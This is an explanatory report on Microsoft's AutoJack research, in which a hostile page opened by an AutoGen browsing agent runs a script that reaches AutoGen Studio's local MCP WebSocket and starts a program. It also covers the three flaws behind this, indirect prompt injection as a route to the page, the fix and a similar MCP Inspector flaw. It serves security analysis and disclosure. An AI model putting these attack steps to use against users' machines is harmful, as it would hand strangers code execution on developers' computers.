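# AutoJack: Microsoft's warning that a web page can hijack an AI browsing agent

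## Browsing agents, local services and AutoGen Studio

AutoJack is the name that Microsoft's security researchers gave to a way of using an AI browsing agent to run a program on the computer where the agent works. Microsoft published the research, by Shaked Ilan and others on its Defender security team, on 18 June 2026. The method joined three flaws in development builds of AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft tool for trying out AI agents, and it began when an agent opened a web page. This was a demonstration. The researchers wrote both the hostile page and the agent that opened it, tried them on a single workstation, and made the Windows calculator start. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, Microsoft reported no use of the method against anyone. Some headlines gave a different impression: TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads* put the attack in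 the present tense, although the article underneath described how it would work "in theory". (RCE stands for remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's computer.)

### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it open and read web pages to carry out a task. The model only takes in text and images and produces text. The software opens pages, clicks and types, usually through a headless browser, which is a web browser that a program runs with no visible window. A headless browser still runs the scripts in a page, which are small programs, included in most web pages, that do things like open menus or update prices.

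AutoGen, the Microsoft Research framework underneath AutoGen Studio, includes a browsing agent named MultimodalWebSurfer. Microsoft's programming reference, *autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer*, describes how it works. On the first request, the agent starts a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and loads a page. It takes a screenshot and draws boxes around the links, buttons and fields. Then it sends the model the marked screenshot, the conversation so far and a list of available actions, such as visiting an address, clicking, scrolling or filling in a field. The model either answers in words or picks an action, which the software carries out in the browser. The software then returns a new screenshot, a description of what it did and the text of the page. The browser stays open for later requests until the developer's program closes it.

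Playwright, a browser-automation project, offers a tool that gives the model a structured outline of the page, similar to what a screen reader uses, instead of a screenshot. This difference matters little for AutoJack, because a browser has to load the page either way.

Where the browser runs matters more. In Microsoft's demonstration, it ran on the developer's own workstation. Microsoft (2025) has also described a cloud service that opens an isolated browser session for each task, and Muralidharan (2026), in *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA*, announced the general release of such a tool. A browser on a remote machine can still load a hostile page, but the programs running alongside it are the remote machine's, not the developer's.

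### Hidden instructions and running scripts

A hostile page can do harm through the text that the model reads. The model receives this text together with the user's request, and current models don't reliably keep the two apart. Whoever controls the page can therefore hide an instruction in it, for example to visit another site or send off some data. Hiding instructions in content that an AI model reads, in order to change what it does, is called indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the model. Microsoft also calls it cross-prompt injection, and says the instructions can be in documents, emails or web pages. On its reference page for MultimodalWebSurfer, Microsoft warns that web pages may be able to do this to the agent. Whether an attempt works depends on the model, which may ignore the hidden text.

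A page can also do harm through its scripts, which the browser runs when it loads the page, without any decision by the model. The model usually never sees a script, because it receives a picture of the page and the readable text, and the script has normally started by the time these arrive. A model that refused every hidden instruction would therefore offer no protection against scripts once the page has loaded. Microsoft makes the same distinction when it discusses Prompt Shields, its filter for prompt injection. The filter may catch hidden text that steers an agent towards a hostile page, but it does not intercept the script that runs once the page is open.

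AutoJack depends on a script on a web page. Prompt injection can lead the agent to the page, but so can an ordinary request. In Microsoft's test, a user gave the agent an address and asked for a summary. The attack doesn't require the model to depart from its instructions, so "hijacking an agent" is slightly misleading because it suggests that somebody took over the model's decisions.

Browsers tightly restrict what scripts in web pages can do. A script can't normally start a program or read through someone's files, so it needs another program to do that.

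### Localhost and why developers trusted it

Localhost is the network name a computer uses for itself. Engineers also call it loopback, because a message to localhost never leaves the machine. Many developer tools run in the background as local services, which are programs that accept requests from other programs on the same computer, and the developer opens the tool's web page in a normal browser. Microsoft's AutoGen Studio works this way, and its installation page gives localhost as the default setting. Other common local services include databases and administration panels, both of which appear in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for people who build agent tools.

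There was a sensible argument for trusting such requests. Another computer can't connect directly to a service that listens only on localhost, so someone scanning the internet for targets won't find it. Anyone who can connect is presumably already at the machine. On a laptop, that person is usually the owner, who could do everything the service does without it, so a password seems to add inconvenience with no benefit. Formal security guidance also makes allowances for local connections. Under the Model Context Protocol guide, developers should refuse unencrypted addresses during sign-in, except loopback addresses during development.

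The argument doesn't account for the browser, which is also a program on the machine and runs scripts that strangers wrote. Although a stranger can't connect to the local service from outside, their script is already running on the same machine as the service.

### The Origin check

Web developers knew about this problem long before AI agents, and they have a standard defense against it. Suppose a developer has a tool running on localhost and opens a hostile site in another tab. A script on that site tries to open a WebSocket to the tool. A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a web page or program and a server, useful for tools that need to show results as they arrive. Nothing looks wrong at the network level, because the connection comes from the same computer.

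But the browser attaches a label called the Origin to the request, identifying the site the page came from, and the script cannot change it. The tool compares the Origin with a short list of accepted addresses, normally only localhost ones, and refuses the connection because the hostile site is not on the list. Microsoft calls this Origin check the right control for a person who opens a hostile site in a browser tab.

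The check identifies the page that a request came from, but unlike a password, it does not show who wants the request carried out or whether that person has permission. It also relies on the browser to label the request with its source. Microsoft reported that AutoGen Studio's check did not stop a page that an agent had opened on the same machine.

### Why an agent tool starts other programs

The part of AutoGen Studio that the researchers reached handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from the AI company Anthropic, presented MCP as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had to write for every data source. An MCP server provides a capability, such as access to a database or control of a browser, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to the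 server.

An MCP server is often a small program on the user's own computer rather than a remote machine. The Model Context Protocol specification defines two standard ways for client and server to communicate. One uses HTTP, the protocol of the web. The other uses standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The specification recommends that clients support this local method whenever possible.

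Under the Model Context Protocol's local method, the client launches the server as a subprocess (a program that another program starts and manages), writes messages to it one per line and reads the replies. The client should restart the server if it stops unexpectedly, and can force it to close if it does not close on request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) version of 28 July kept this arrangement.

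An MCP client therefore has a legitimate reason to start other programs. Normally the user chooses which ones, by installing a server or filling in the client's settings. This is about as safe as installing any other software. It is unsafe if a stranger can choose, because the client will then start the stranger's program with the user's permissions.

### The confused deputy

Microsoft describes the agent in AutoJack as a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

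Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

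Hardy argued that the code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler extra permission for a different purpose. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, but no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. Hardy thought it was hopeless to have the compiler check for forbidden file names, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user could then give the compiler only the access that the user already had.

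In AutoJack the outsider is the author of the web page, who can't reach the developer's local services. The agent's browser can, simply because of where it runs. AutoGen Studio fits Hardy's description at least as well as the agent does, though. It had the power to start programs under the developer's account, and it used that power for a stranger. Being on the right machine stood in for having permission. (The Model Context Protocol guide uses "confused deputy" for a different problem, in which an attacker exploits consent that a user gave earlier to an intermediary server.)

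### AutoGen Studio and its users

Microsoft released AutoGen in September 2023 as an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task. AutoGen Studio adds a graphical interface, so people can build these systems with little or no code. The paper *AutoGen Studio* (Dibia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a tool for prototyping, debugging and evaluating teams of agents, which most developers found hard to set up and harder to fix. Microsoft's documentation lists four parts: the Team Builder, where users assemble a team of agents; the Playground, where they run it and watch the agents' messages; the Gallery, where they import other people's components; and a Deployment section, which helps them export the result.

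According to Microsoft's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing AutoGen Studio*, an early version had more than 154,000 downloads between January and May of that year. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a package many times. Microsoft's impression, based on posts on GitHub, Discord and YouTube, was that users could install the tool and were keen to test ideas quickly, but had limited programming skills. They were using it to produce travel plans, brochures and market research.

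Microsoft told these users that the tool was not ready for production. In the launch announcement, it warned that AutoGen Studio did not focus on authentication (checking who is making a request). In the documentation, Microsoft calls the tool a research prototype and encourages users to run agents' code inside Docker, which keeps a program in a separate container. Microsoft also advises anyone who wants a finished product to build one on the AutoGen framework and add the security themselves.

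The warnings count in Microsoft's favour, and the researchers described each of the three flaws as a reasonable shortcut for a prototype. But AutoJack could work against a developer experimenting on a laptop, which is close to the tool's intended use, while a warning about production mostly brings to mind a company running the tool on a server for its customers. A user with limited programming skills would probably not have guessed that it was risky to run a summarising agent alongside a prototyping tool.

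By June 2026 Microsoft had also largely moved on from AutoGen. On 1 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other toolkit for building agents. The company wrote that it would continue to support both older projects but put most of its investment into the new one. According to Microsoft's migration guide, the core teams behind the two projects were also developing Agent Framework. In a statement emailed to VentureBeat, Microsoft used the phrase "maintenance mode", which was not in the announcement, and promised continued bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Eric Zhu, an AutoGen maintainer, made much the same promise in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, when the project had 559 contributors.

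In its 2026 introduction to the *AutoGen* code, Microsoft states that the framework is in maintenance mode and "community managed going forward", and it directs new users to Agent Framework. This does not make clear who would be responsible for the next security fix. The maintainers did change the source code after the researchers reported the AutoJack flaws.

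## What Microsoft demonstrated

Microsoft (2026) tested AutoJack with two small programs that its researchers wrote for the test. One was a web server that supplied the hostile page. The other was an AI agent named Web Content Summarizer, with a simple form for entering a web address. AutoGen Studio ran on the same Windows workstation, on its default network port.

### The calculator test

The summarizer passed the address of a web page to AutoGen's browsing agent, MultimodalWebSurfer, and told it to open the page and summarize the content. Microsoft's screenshots show the summarizer working correctly on an ordinary website, and the researchers described it as the kind of agent anyone could build on the framework.

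They then gave the agent the address of the hostile page, which contained little besides a script. The agent's headless browser loaded the page and ran the script, which opened a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio and sent a request to start a program. Within seconds, the Windows calculator appeared on the desktop.

Security researchers often use the calculator for this sort of test because it is harmless and everyone can see that it has opened. According to Microsoft, AutoGen Studio would also have started a command shell. An attacker with a command shell can do most of what the computer's user can do.

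AutoGen Studio started the calculator, not the browser or the agent. The script only opened a connection and sent a request, which web pages are normally allowed to do, so the attack did not need a flaw in the browser. The calculator ran under the developer's account because AutoGen Studio did. A developer's account can usually read source code and saved passwords. If AutoGen Studio had run under an account with fewer privileges, the attacker's program would have had fewer too.

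The name AutoJack comes from carjacking. Microsoft compares the attacker to a carjacker who seizes the agent and drives it across the boundary around the developer's machine. The comparison may be inexact, because the agent went only where its user had sent it.

Microsoft traced the result to three flaws in AutoGen Studio's MCP code and matched each to a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the mistakes that make software insecure.

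### An Origin check that accepted localhost

AutoGen Studio accepted an MCP connection only if the Origin label on the request identified localhost by name or numerical address. The server has to decide which pages may connect because the browser rule that generally stops a script on one site from reading data on another does not cover WebSockets. MITRE's *CWE-1385*, the catalogue entry Microsoft chose for this flaw, lists three earlier cases in which a server on a developer's own machine did not check the Origin at all, so web pages could use it to steal the developer's code.

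The designers of AutoGen Studio assumed that a request with a localhost label must come from a page on the developer's own machine, in practice the tool's own interface. According to Microsoft, the assumption failed because the hostile page was open in a browser that belonged to an agent on the same machine, and so counted as local. (This explanation has a gap in it, which the discussion of the Origin label below sets out.)

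CWE-1385 is called "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", but MITRE's definition also includes products that check the source of a connection improperly. The tool did validate the Origin, so the name doesn't quite fit it.

### MCP connections that skipped the login

AutoGen Studio also had an optional login system. One component checked that the sender of each incoming request had logged in before passing the request to the code that handled it. But the component skipped this check for some requests, including all those related to MCP.

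The designers did this deliberately, because a component of this kind can't control the opening of a WebSocket the way it controls an ordinary web request. They left the login check to the code that accepted each WebSocket connection, but the code for MCP connections never did the check. Microsoft classified this flaw as CWE-306, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function".

As a result, switching on a login did not help. Microsoft listed four settings: no login, or a login through GitHub, Microsoft's own sign-in system or Google's Firebase. All three logins protected ordinary requests to AutoGen Studio but not MCP connections. A developer who turned one on would have seen a login screen and reasonably concluded that the tool was closed to strangers.

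The documentation would have encouraged that conclusion. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Features*, once a developer enables the login, every part of AutoGen Studio's programming interface except the login pages requires it, and WebSocket connections require a token (a string of characters that proves the user has logged in). The document lists no exception for MCP. But Microsoft labels the whole feature experimental and presents it mainly as a way for several people to share the tool, each with their own settings and data, not as a defence against hostile web pages.

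The general warnings about AutoGen Studio would not have alerted anyone to this flaw either. Dibia and colleagues list some of the security work the prototype lacks, such as rigorous tests of whether users can persuade the model to break its rules, and limits on which data the model can see. These are risks from the model's behaviour, whereas the missing login check is an ordinary web security problem that would exist even if the tool had no AI in it.

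### A command taken from the request

An MCP client needs a program's name and launch options to start an MCP server on the user's computer. The development build of AutoGen Studio took both from the connection request, decoded them, and started whatever program was named without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

The designers presumably expected these requests to come only from AutoGen Studio's own interface, where a user sets up tools for an agent. There, the user chooses what to run on their own computer, so a list of permitted programs would mostly get in the way. That reasoning fails if a stranger's web page can send the requests, because the stranger then chooses what runs on the user's computer.

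AutoGen Studio did not check that the program was a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server either. The calculator isn't one. But under MCP's local method, the client starts a program before exchanging messages with it, so the calculator would already be running by the time the client could notice that it wasn't answering.

Microsoft classed this flaw as CWE-78, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command". In AutoGen Studio, the request supplied the entire command. The name suggests a subtler mistake, in which a program builds a command partly from outside text and fails to remove characters that change its meaning.

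This is the least defensible of the three shortcuts, even in a prototype. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the technical standard for these connections, warns that servers might receive connections in unexpected ways and that "a server should not trust that any input is valid". Its example is text that a server puts into a database query, and a request that names a program to run is much more dangerous.

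### Why the chain needs all three

If AutoGen Studio had refused the connection at the Origin check, the hostile page could not have reached the other two flaws, although other programs on the computer still could have. Requiring a login token in the MCP code would have stopped the page unless it had one, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it did. If AutoGen Studio had kept a list of permitted programs, the page could still have connected and started one of the developer's approved tools, which might have caused trouble, but not a program of the attacker's choice.

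Each shortcut also looked safer than it was because it relied on a protection elsewhere in the tool that was missing. Accepting any command is fairly harmless if only the developer can log in and send one, and so is skipping the login if only the developer's own pages can connect.

AutoGen Studio's login is off by default, and developers must turn it on when they start the program. With the login off, even a correct check in the MCP code would have had nothing to verify. For developers who kept the default setting, the attack therefore relied on two flaws and the absence of a login. The missing check mattered only to developers who had turned the login on. Microsoft counts three flaws because it is describing the software as a whole, including the settings that should have stopped the attack. In its account of the test, Microsoft does not say which login setting the researchers used.

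The flaws could be exploited only if a development build of AutoGen Studio containing the MCP code was running and a browsing agent on the same computer opened the hostile page.

### What the model had to do

The AI model made very little difference to the outcome. By default, Microsoft's browsing agent starts on the Bing search page, and in the calculator test the obvious next step was to visit the address the user had supplied. The browser then loaded the page and ran the script.

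The model's only decision was whether to open the address, and it opened it, as the user wanted. After that, the attack did not require the model to follow any instructions. The hostile page contained none, since its only meaningful content was a script.

Microsoft did not name the model it used, but any model that could follow a simple request to open a page would probably have given the same result. The omission would be serious in a test of prompt injection, because models differ a good deal in how easily hidden text can mislead them.

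An attacker would use persuasion earlier, to get the agent to visit the page. Microsoft suggested several ways to do this, such as leaving a malicious comment on a legitimate news site or hiding an instruction in something the agent reads before it reaches the page. Microsoft did not report testing these methods. In its reported test, a person typed the page's address into a form.

That simple route may also be the most realistic. People use a summarising tool for pages they haven't read, so an attacker only has to send someone a link that looks worth summarising. Microsoft correctly wrote that the attack needs no user interaction beyond getting the agent to load the page, but in the demonstration a user's action led the agent to load it.

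### The unexplained Origin label

Microsoft says the hostile page passed the Origin check because the agent's browser was running on the developer's machine, and anything the browser loaded inherited the machine's localhost identity. The Hacker News repeated this explanation, but browsers don't put the machine's identity in the Origin label.

In the WebSocket standard, Fette and Melnikov give the example of a script from one site that opens a connection to a server with a different name. The label names the site that supplied the script, regardless of where the browser is running or whether a person or an agent is using it. If the hostile page came from the attacker's site, its label should have named that site, and AutoGen Studio should have refused the connection.

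Microsoft's researchers write that a script in the headless browser takes its origin from the page the agent navigated to, which agrees with the standard. In the same sentence they conclude that this origin satisfies AutoGen Studio's check. That doesn't follow, because the agent had navigated to the attacker's page and the list of accepted addresses contained only localhost.

The browser was headless, but that doesn't explain it either. On its reference page for the browsing agent, Microsoft describes an ordinary copy of Chromium controlled by Playwright and mentions no change to how the browser labels its requests.

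The standard recognises that an Origin check is no use against a program that is not a browser, because such a program can put any label it likes on a request. Some of the agent tools that Microsoft lists as risky are in this group, because they run code directly without a web page. But in the calculator test, the connection came from a script in a web page. Fette and Melnikov write that the check is meant for this case, to protect a server when the browser is trustworthy but the script's author is not.

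Microsoft's written account does not give the label that AutoGen Studio actually received or the address from which the researchers served the hostile page, though both would help settle the matter. Microsoft uses a placeholder for the address and calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept".

Microsoft reported that the calculator opened, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the published explanation does not account for the connection that made it open, so it does not establish exactly which conditions the attack requires.

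### How much one test can establish

Microsoft's demonstration went all the way from a web page to a running program, which is more convincing than a list of flaws that might combine in theory. A single success shows that the attack is possible. That is usually all the software's maintainers need, since they can repair a flaw without knowing how often anyone would have exploited it.

The demonstration provides little information about how reliable the attack is. Microsoft described one workstation with one browsing agent, under conditions the researchers had arranged. Microsoft did not report how many times they ran the test or whether the test ever failed.

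Microsoft also does not report opening the same page in a normal browser tab on the same computer, though it states that the Origin check would stop the attack there. Running that test and publishing both labels would have resolved the uncertainty about the Origin check. Microsoft seems to have worked out the effect of the login settings by reading the code, since it does not report testing each one. For that flaw, reading the code is good evidence because it shows whether a check exists.

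The Hacker News independently confirmed the missing login check and the unrestricted command. It examined two test versions of AutoGen Studio and found that the MCP code took its command straight from the request and did not check who sent the request. It did not report repeating the attack, so the evidence that a hostile page could get past the Origin check still comes only from Microsoft.

Microsoft sells Defender, the security product whose research team did this work, and recommends it and several of its other products at length in the same post. But Microsoft also makes AutoGen Studio, so it had little to gain from inventing a flaw in it. Its commercial interest is more of a reason to be careful with the post's broader claims than with the report of the test.

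The test can't show how many people were at risk or how often attackers use the method. The number at risk depends on how many developers had an affected build and ran a browsing agent beside it, and Microsoft gives no estimate.

### Is localhost still a trust boundary?

Microsoft's researchers concluded from the test that, in general, "localhost stops being a trust boundary" when an agent can both browse the open web and communicate with privileged services on the same computer. A trust boundary separates requests that a system accepts without checking from those it has to check. Many developer tools place this boundary around the computer itself.

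The researchers said the problem arises when a developer tool has a powerful local service, the service accepts requests because they come from localhost or an approved page, and the user regularly runs, on the same machine, an agent that will open any web page. Microsoft expects the same combination in other software. It considers this more important than the individual bugs in AutoGen Studio, which it says can no longer be exploited in current builds.

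Ordinary browsers had already weakened the boundary, so "stops being" overstates the change. The attacks on the three older servers in MITRE's list needed only a developer with a browser.

The risk that agents add depends partly on the unexplained label. If a hostile page can pass an Origin check because an agent opened it, agents have broken a defence that works for people, and the strong form of Microsoft's claim is correct. If the check works equally well in an agent's browser, the added risk is smaller but still worth worrying about, because agents open many pages, often with nobody watching, and some of those pages will be hostile. Local services with a weak check or no check would be exposed more often, but a service with a sound Origin check would be about as safe from web pages as before.

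Neither an Origin header nor a connection from localhost shows that the developer wants a program to run. MITRE lists Origin checks and user logins as separate remedies for this reason, and Fette and Melnikov treated them separately in 2011, long before AI browsing agents existed.

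## What the code and package records show

Developers could get the vulnerable MCP code in two ways. They could build AutoGen Studio from Microsoft's source code on GitHub after the maintainers added the MCP feature and before they fixed it on 11 March 2026, or they could install one of two test versions from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which Python's installer, pip, downloads packages. People who installed the tool in the ordinary way got an older version without the feature, so AutoJack could not have worked against them.

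Microsoft mentioned only the developers who built from source and wrote that the vulnerable code was "never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". The Hacker News examined the packages and disputed that claim.

### What each side inspected

Microsoft's researchers downloaded and inspected AutoGen Studio 0.4.2.2, the current stable version. The file that handles MCP connections was missing, and the main application set up no addresses for them. The researchers also searched all 55 Python files for those addresses and for the name of the settings that start an MCP server, and found neither. The check is convincing for this one version, because no setting can switch on code that isn't in the package.

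Microsoft wrote that "the affected code never shipped in a published package", a claim that covers every version, but it did not report opening any package other than 0.4.2.2.

The Hacker News downloaded two others from PyPI, the development versions 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the missing login check and the unrestricted command in them. It didn't say which Origin check they used.

This is one news outlet's reading of the code, but it is probably right. Whether a package contains a particular piece of code is a factual question, and anyone could check it because the files were still on PyPI when the article came out.

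### Whether a pre-release counts as a release

The two versions are pre-releases, which pip skips unless the user adds an option or asks for the exact version. The Hacker News therefore agreed with Microsoft that a plain install was never exposed and accepted Microsoft's statement as true of the stable version.

The disagreement is partly about the word "release". Many developers use it only for a version they recommend to the public, and the MCP code was never in a release in that sense. Websites that track packages also differ on which version is the latest. In April 2026, Dibia and colleagues listed 0.4.2.2 as the current version on the project's PyPI page. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, a page of download statistics, listed 0.4.3.dev2 as the latest.

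Microsoft's other statements are harder to defend this way. A pre-release on PyPI is a published package in any normal sense. Microsoft also wrote that only developers who built the tool from GitHub were exposed, but people who installed 0.4.3.dev2 from PyPI didn't build anything. If they read that users who install from PyPI "aren't exposed", they could reasonably have concluded that they were safe.

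People who wanted to try the MCP feature also had a plausible reason to choose a pre-release, since building from source took more work. In the installation notes from that summer, Dibia and colleagues recommended PyPI to everyone who didn't plan to modify the source. Building from source meant installing extra tools and compiling the interface, and they asked for some familiarity with React, a toolkit for web interfaces.

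Some press coverage repeated Microsoft's account without this complication. Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution* said that Microsoft had fixed the flaws before any affected code reached a public PyPI release, and that users who installed from PyPI were not affected.

### A contradiction in Microsoft's post

Part of Microsoft's post fits The Hacker News's finding better than it fits Microsoft's own conclusion. Microsoft wrote that the code that skipped the login check was "in the version on PyPI". It also wrote that none of the login settings protected MCP connections, and that this was true of "the released package". Later in the same post, Microsoft says that the released package has no MCP connections.

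The instruction to skip the login check, as Microsoft quotes it, names the MCP addresses. Microsoft's search of 0.4.2.2 found no mention of those addresses, so the passage can't be describing that version. This also rules out reconciling the statements by supposing that 0.4.2.2 contained the instruction as a harmless leftover, without the MCP code it was meant for.

The researchers may have been reading one of the pre-releases when they wrote the passage, in which case they were looking at an affected PyPI package. Or they may have been reading the source code on GitHub and mislabelled it. Microsoft hasn't explained the passage, so it only weakly supports The Hacker News's account. The outlet's direct inspection is much better evidence.

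### How long the flawed code was available

GitHub keeps a dated log of every commit, or recorded change to the source code. According to Microsoft's log, Victor Dibia, lead author on the AutoGen Studio paper, made the repair in commit b047730 on 11 March 2026. The date of the second pre-release comes from pepy.tech, which doesn't list a date for the first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Dibia updates AutoGen Studio's source code |
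| 23 July 2025 | Version 0.4.3.dev2 appears on PyPI |
| 2 October 2025 | Microsoft adds a maintenance notice to AutoGen's introduction |
| 11 March 2026 | Dibia commits the repair |
| 18 June 2026 | Microsoft publishes the AutoJack research |
| 19 June 2026 | The Hacker News finds both pre-releases still available |

The repair came 231 days after the second pre-release, and Microsoft's public explanation came 99 days later. Windows Report described the period of exposure as "brief", though it lasted more than seven months.

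The source code was probably vulnerable for slightly longer than the package. In early August 2025, Dibia and colleagues' latest change to the Studio code was still the one from 16 July. If the maintainers built 0.4.3.dev2 from that code, the code already contained the MCP feature a week before the package came out. The title of the July update includes "Workbenches", AutoGen's name for sets of tools that agents can use, but not "MCP", so it doesn't confirm that the feature was added that day.

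These records don't show that Microsoft was slow to act. The flaw was available for 231 days, but Microsoft hasn't published the date on which its researchers reported it, except that it was certainly before 11 March. Dibia may well have fixed the problem within days of hearing about it. Microsoft's log for the main branch, the shared working copy of the source, lists no changes in the 158 days between 4 October 2025 and the repair. That gap is not surprising, because the project had just gone into maintenance mode.

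Microsoft may have waited 99 days between the repair and the disclosure to give users time to update before attackers learned how the flaw worked, as security teams often do. But the delay could help only people who built from source, since they could fetch the corrected code. Users of the pre-releases had no new package to install.

The flaw also wasn't really secret during those 99 days. Dibia's commit was publicly titled "harden MCP WebSocket endpoint", and according to a comment in the repaired code that Microsoft quotes, the change stops attackers from supplying their own start-up settings. An attacker who followed the project could have worked out what was wrong with the older code, while ordinary users who didn't read commit logs had no warning. There is no evidence that any attacker took advantage of this.

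Dibia made another security fix on 25 March, to restrict which outside code AutoGen will load when a configuration names it. In AutoGen Studio's own folder, that commit changed only the introductory notes. By early August 2026, Dibia and colleagues had added a security section to those notes, repeating the documentation's warnings that the tool is a research prototype. In the notes, they still recommended installing from PyPI and did not warn readers about the two pre-releases.

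### What the repair changed

In the flawed version, a single request opened the WebSocket and named the program for AutoGen Studio to start. The repaired version separates these steps, as Microsoft describes. First, an ordinary web request delivers the start-up settings, including the program's name, and the server stores them under a unique identifier. A second request opens the WebSocket and supplies only the identifier. The server looks up the stored settings and deletes the entry, so each identifier works only once. If the server doesn't recognise the identifier, it closes the connection.

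The repaired server no longer reads a command from the request that opens the WebSocket, so the hostile page in the calculator test would fail even if its connection passed the Origin check. This is useful because Microsoft never fully explained how the page passed that check.

Dibia also removed MCP requests from the list that the login check skips. The two changes work well together, because the command now arrives in an ordinary web request, which the login check can control.

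Developers who leave the login off benefit only from the change to how settings arrive.

Microsoft recommends a list of permitted programs to people who build their own applications on AutoGen, but doesn't mention one among the changes. So apparently anyone the repaired server accepts can still ask it to start any program.

Microsoft describes the repair in enough detail to make it believable that the attack no longer works, but it doesn't report rerunning the calculator test on the repaired code.

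A developer who built the tool from source can't tell from the version number whether their copy includes the fix. Microsoft gives the number in AutoGen Studio's configuration file as 0.7.2, but Dibia and colleagues last changed that file on 6 August 2025, seven months before the fix, in a commit titled "Update version 0.7.2". Copies from that autumn and winter would therefore show the same number and still have the flaws. The developer can check reliably by looking for commit b047730 in the copy.

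### What the download figures can reveal

AutoGen Studio had 31,724 downloads from PyPI in the 30 days to about 20 June 2026, and 1,155,724 since the package first appeared, according to pepy.tech. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people were exposed.

Both include automated traffic. Software teams often automatically reinstall every package each time they test a change, so one project can generate many downloads without any new users. The spread of downloads across versions suggests this happens a lot here. In the latest quarter, version 0.1.5 was the second most downloaded, although it is several generations out of date and an install that doesn't specify a version would never select it.

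Most of the downloads were of packages without the MCP code. Version 0.4.2.2 accounted for about 30,600 of the roughly 91,000 downloads in the quarter, and seven older stable versions listed by name on pepy.tech added about 17,500. Microsoft reported inspecting only 0.4.2.2, but the older versions probably didn't contain a feature that a later one lacked.

pepy.tech groups the remaining 43,000 downloads under "Other", and doesn't show the two pre-releases separately. They must be somewhere in that group, if anyone downloaded them during the quarter.

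pepy.tech appears to rank versions by downloads, and the least downloaded of the eight it lists had about 1,700. The two pre-releases, which aren't on the list, should therefore have had at most roughly 3,400 downloads together, less than 4% of the quarter's total, and the real figure could be close to zero.

This limit applies only to the spring of 2026. The pre-releases came out the previous summer, and interest in a test version is usually highest when it is new. Someone who installed one in July 2025 and kept it would have been just as exposed in June 2026, but the quarterly figures would not include that download.

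No comparable figure exists for developers who built AutoGen Studio from GitHub. They may have outnumbered the pre-release users, since Microsoft's post presents building from source as the way to get MCP support. But the extra work may have put most people off. In both groups, only those who also ran a browsing agent alongside AutoGen Studio were at risk, and they were probably a small fraction of its users.

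### The pre-releases after disclosure

A maintainer who finds a serious flaw in a package on PyPI can "yank" the affected version. The files stay available, but pip ignores them unless someone asks for that exact version. Yanking takes little effort and keeps new users away from the flawed version, but it doesn't remove copies that are already installed.

The Hacker News reported on 19 June 2026 that the maintainers had neither yanked the two pre-releases nor published a package containing the fix. There appears to be no public record that they have done either since. The AutoGen Studio folder showed no new commits in early August. The project is in maintenance mode, so a new package may never come, although Microsoft promised continued security patches.

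People with a pre-release therefore had to switch to the source code or go back to 0.4.2.2 and lose the MCP feature. An ordinary upgrade would probably have left the pre-release in place, because pip treats 0.4.3.dev2 as newer than 0.4.2.2.

The AutoJack flaws also seem to have no number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register that numbers each known flaw and usually lists the affected versions. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News gives a CVE number for AutoJack, although The Hacker News cites two for Microsoft's earlier research on Semantic Kernel. Microsoft hasn't said why, but it may have decided that a flaw it considered fixed "during development" didn't need one.

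Many companies rely on scanners that compare the software on their computers with CVE records. Whether or not the lack of a record was deliberate, such a scanner would not be expected to flag 0.4.3.dev1 or 0.4.3.dev2 without one. Microsoft also warned that its own inventory of vulnerable software might miss Python packages that users install with pip.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have corrected its statement about PyPI either. On 19 August 2026, two months after The Hacker News reported the pre-releases, Microsoft's post still had the June wording.

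## Similar flaws found in other agent software

Between June 2025 and August 2026, researchers published about ten other flaws that let a web page reach an agent tool on someone's own computer, or a library for building such tools. Most arose because the software, like AutoGen Studio, treated any connection from the same machine as coming from the developer's own software. The other flaws could be exploited when a person opened the page in an ordinary browser, and only in AutoJack did an agent open it. The evidence that local agent tools are poorly protected is therefore much stronger than the evidence that browsing agents make them easier to attack.

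### Web pages that reached developers' tools

*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) described a very similar flaw a year before AutoJack. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, has a web interface and a background service that starts the servers. The service ran the command contained in a request without checking who had sent it, so a web page that a developer visited could start a program on the developer's computer. Developers were supposed to run Inspector only on trusted networks, and localhost seemed to be one.

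Anthropic fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-49596) in version 0.14.1. Inspector now creates a random token for each session, which the interface must send, and checks the Origin label. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the flaw on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. The security company Tenable also claims to have discovered it. Lumelsky found copies of Inspector that anyone on the internet could reach, but did not report any attacks on them.

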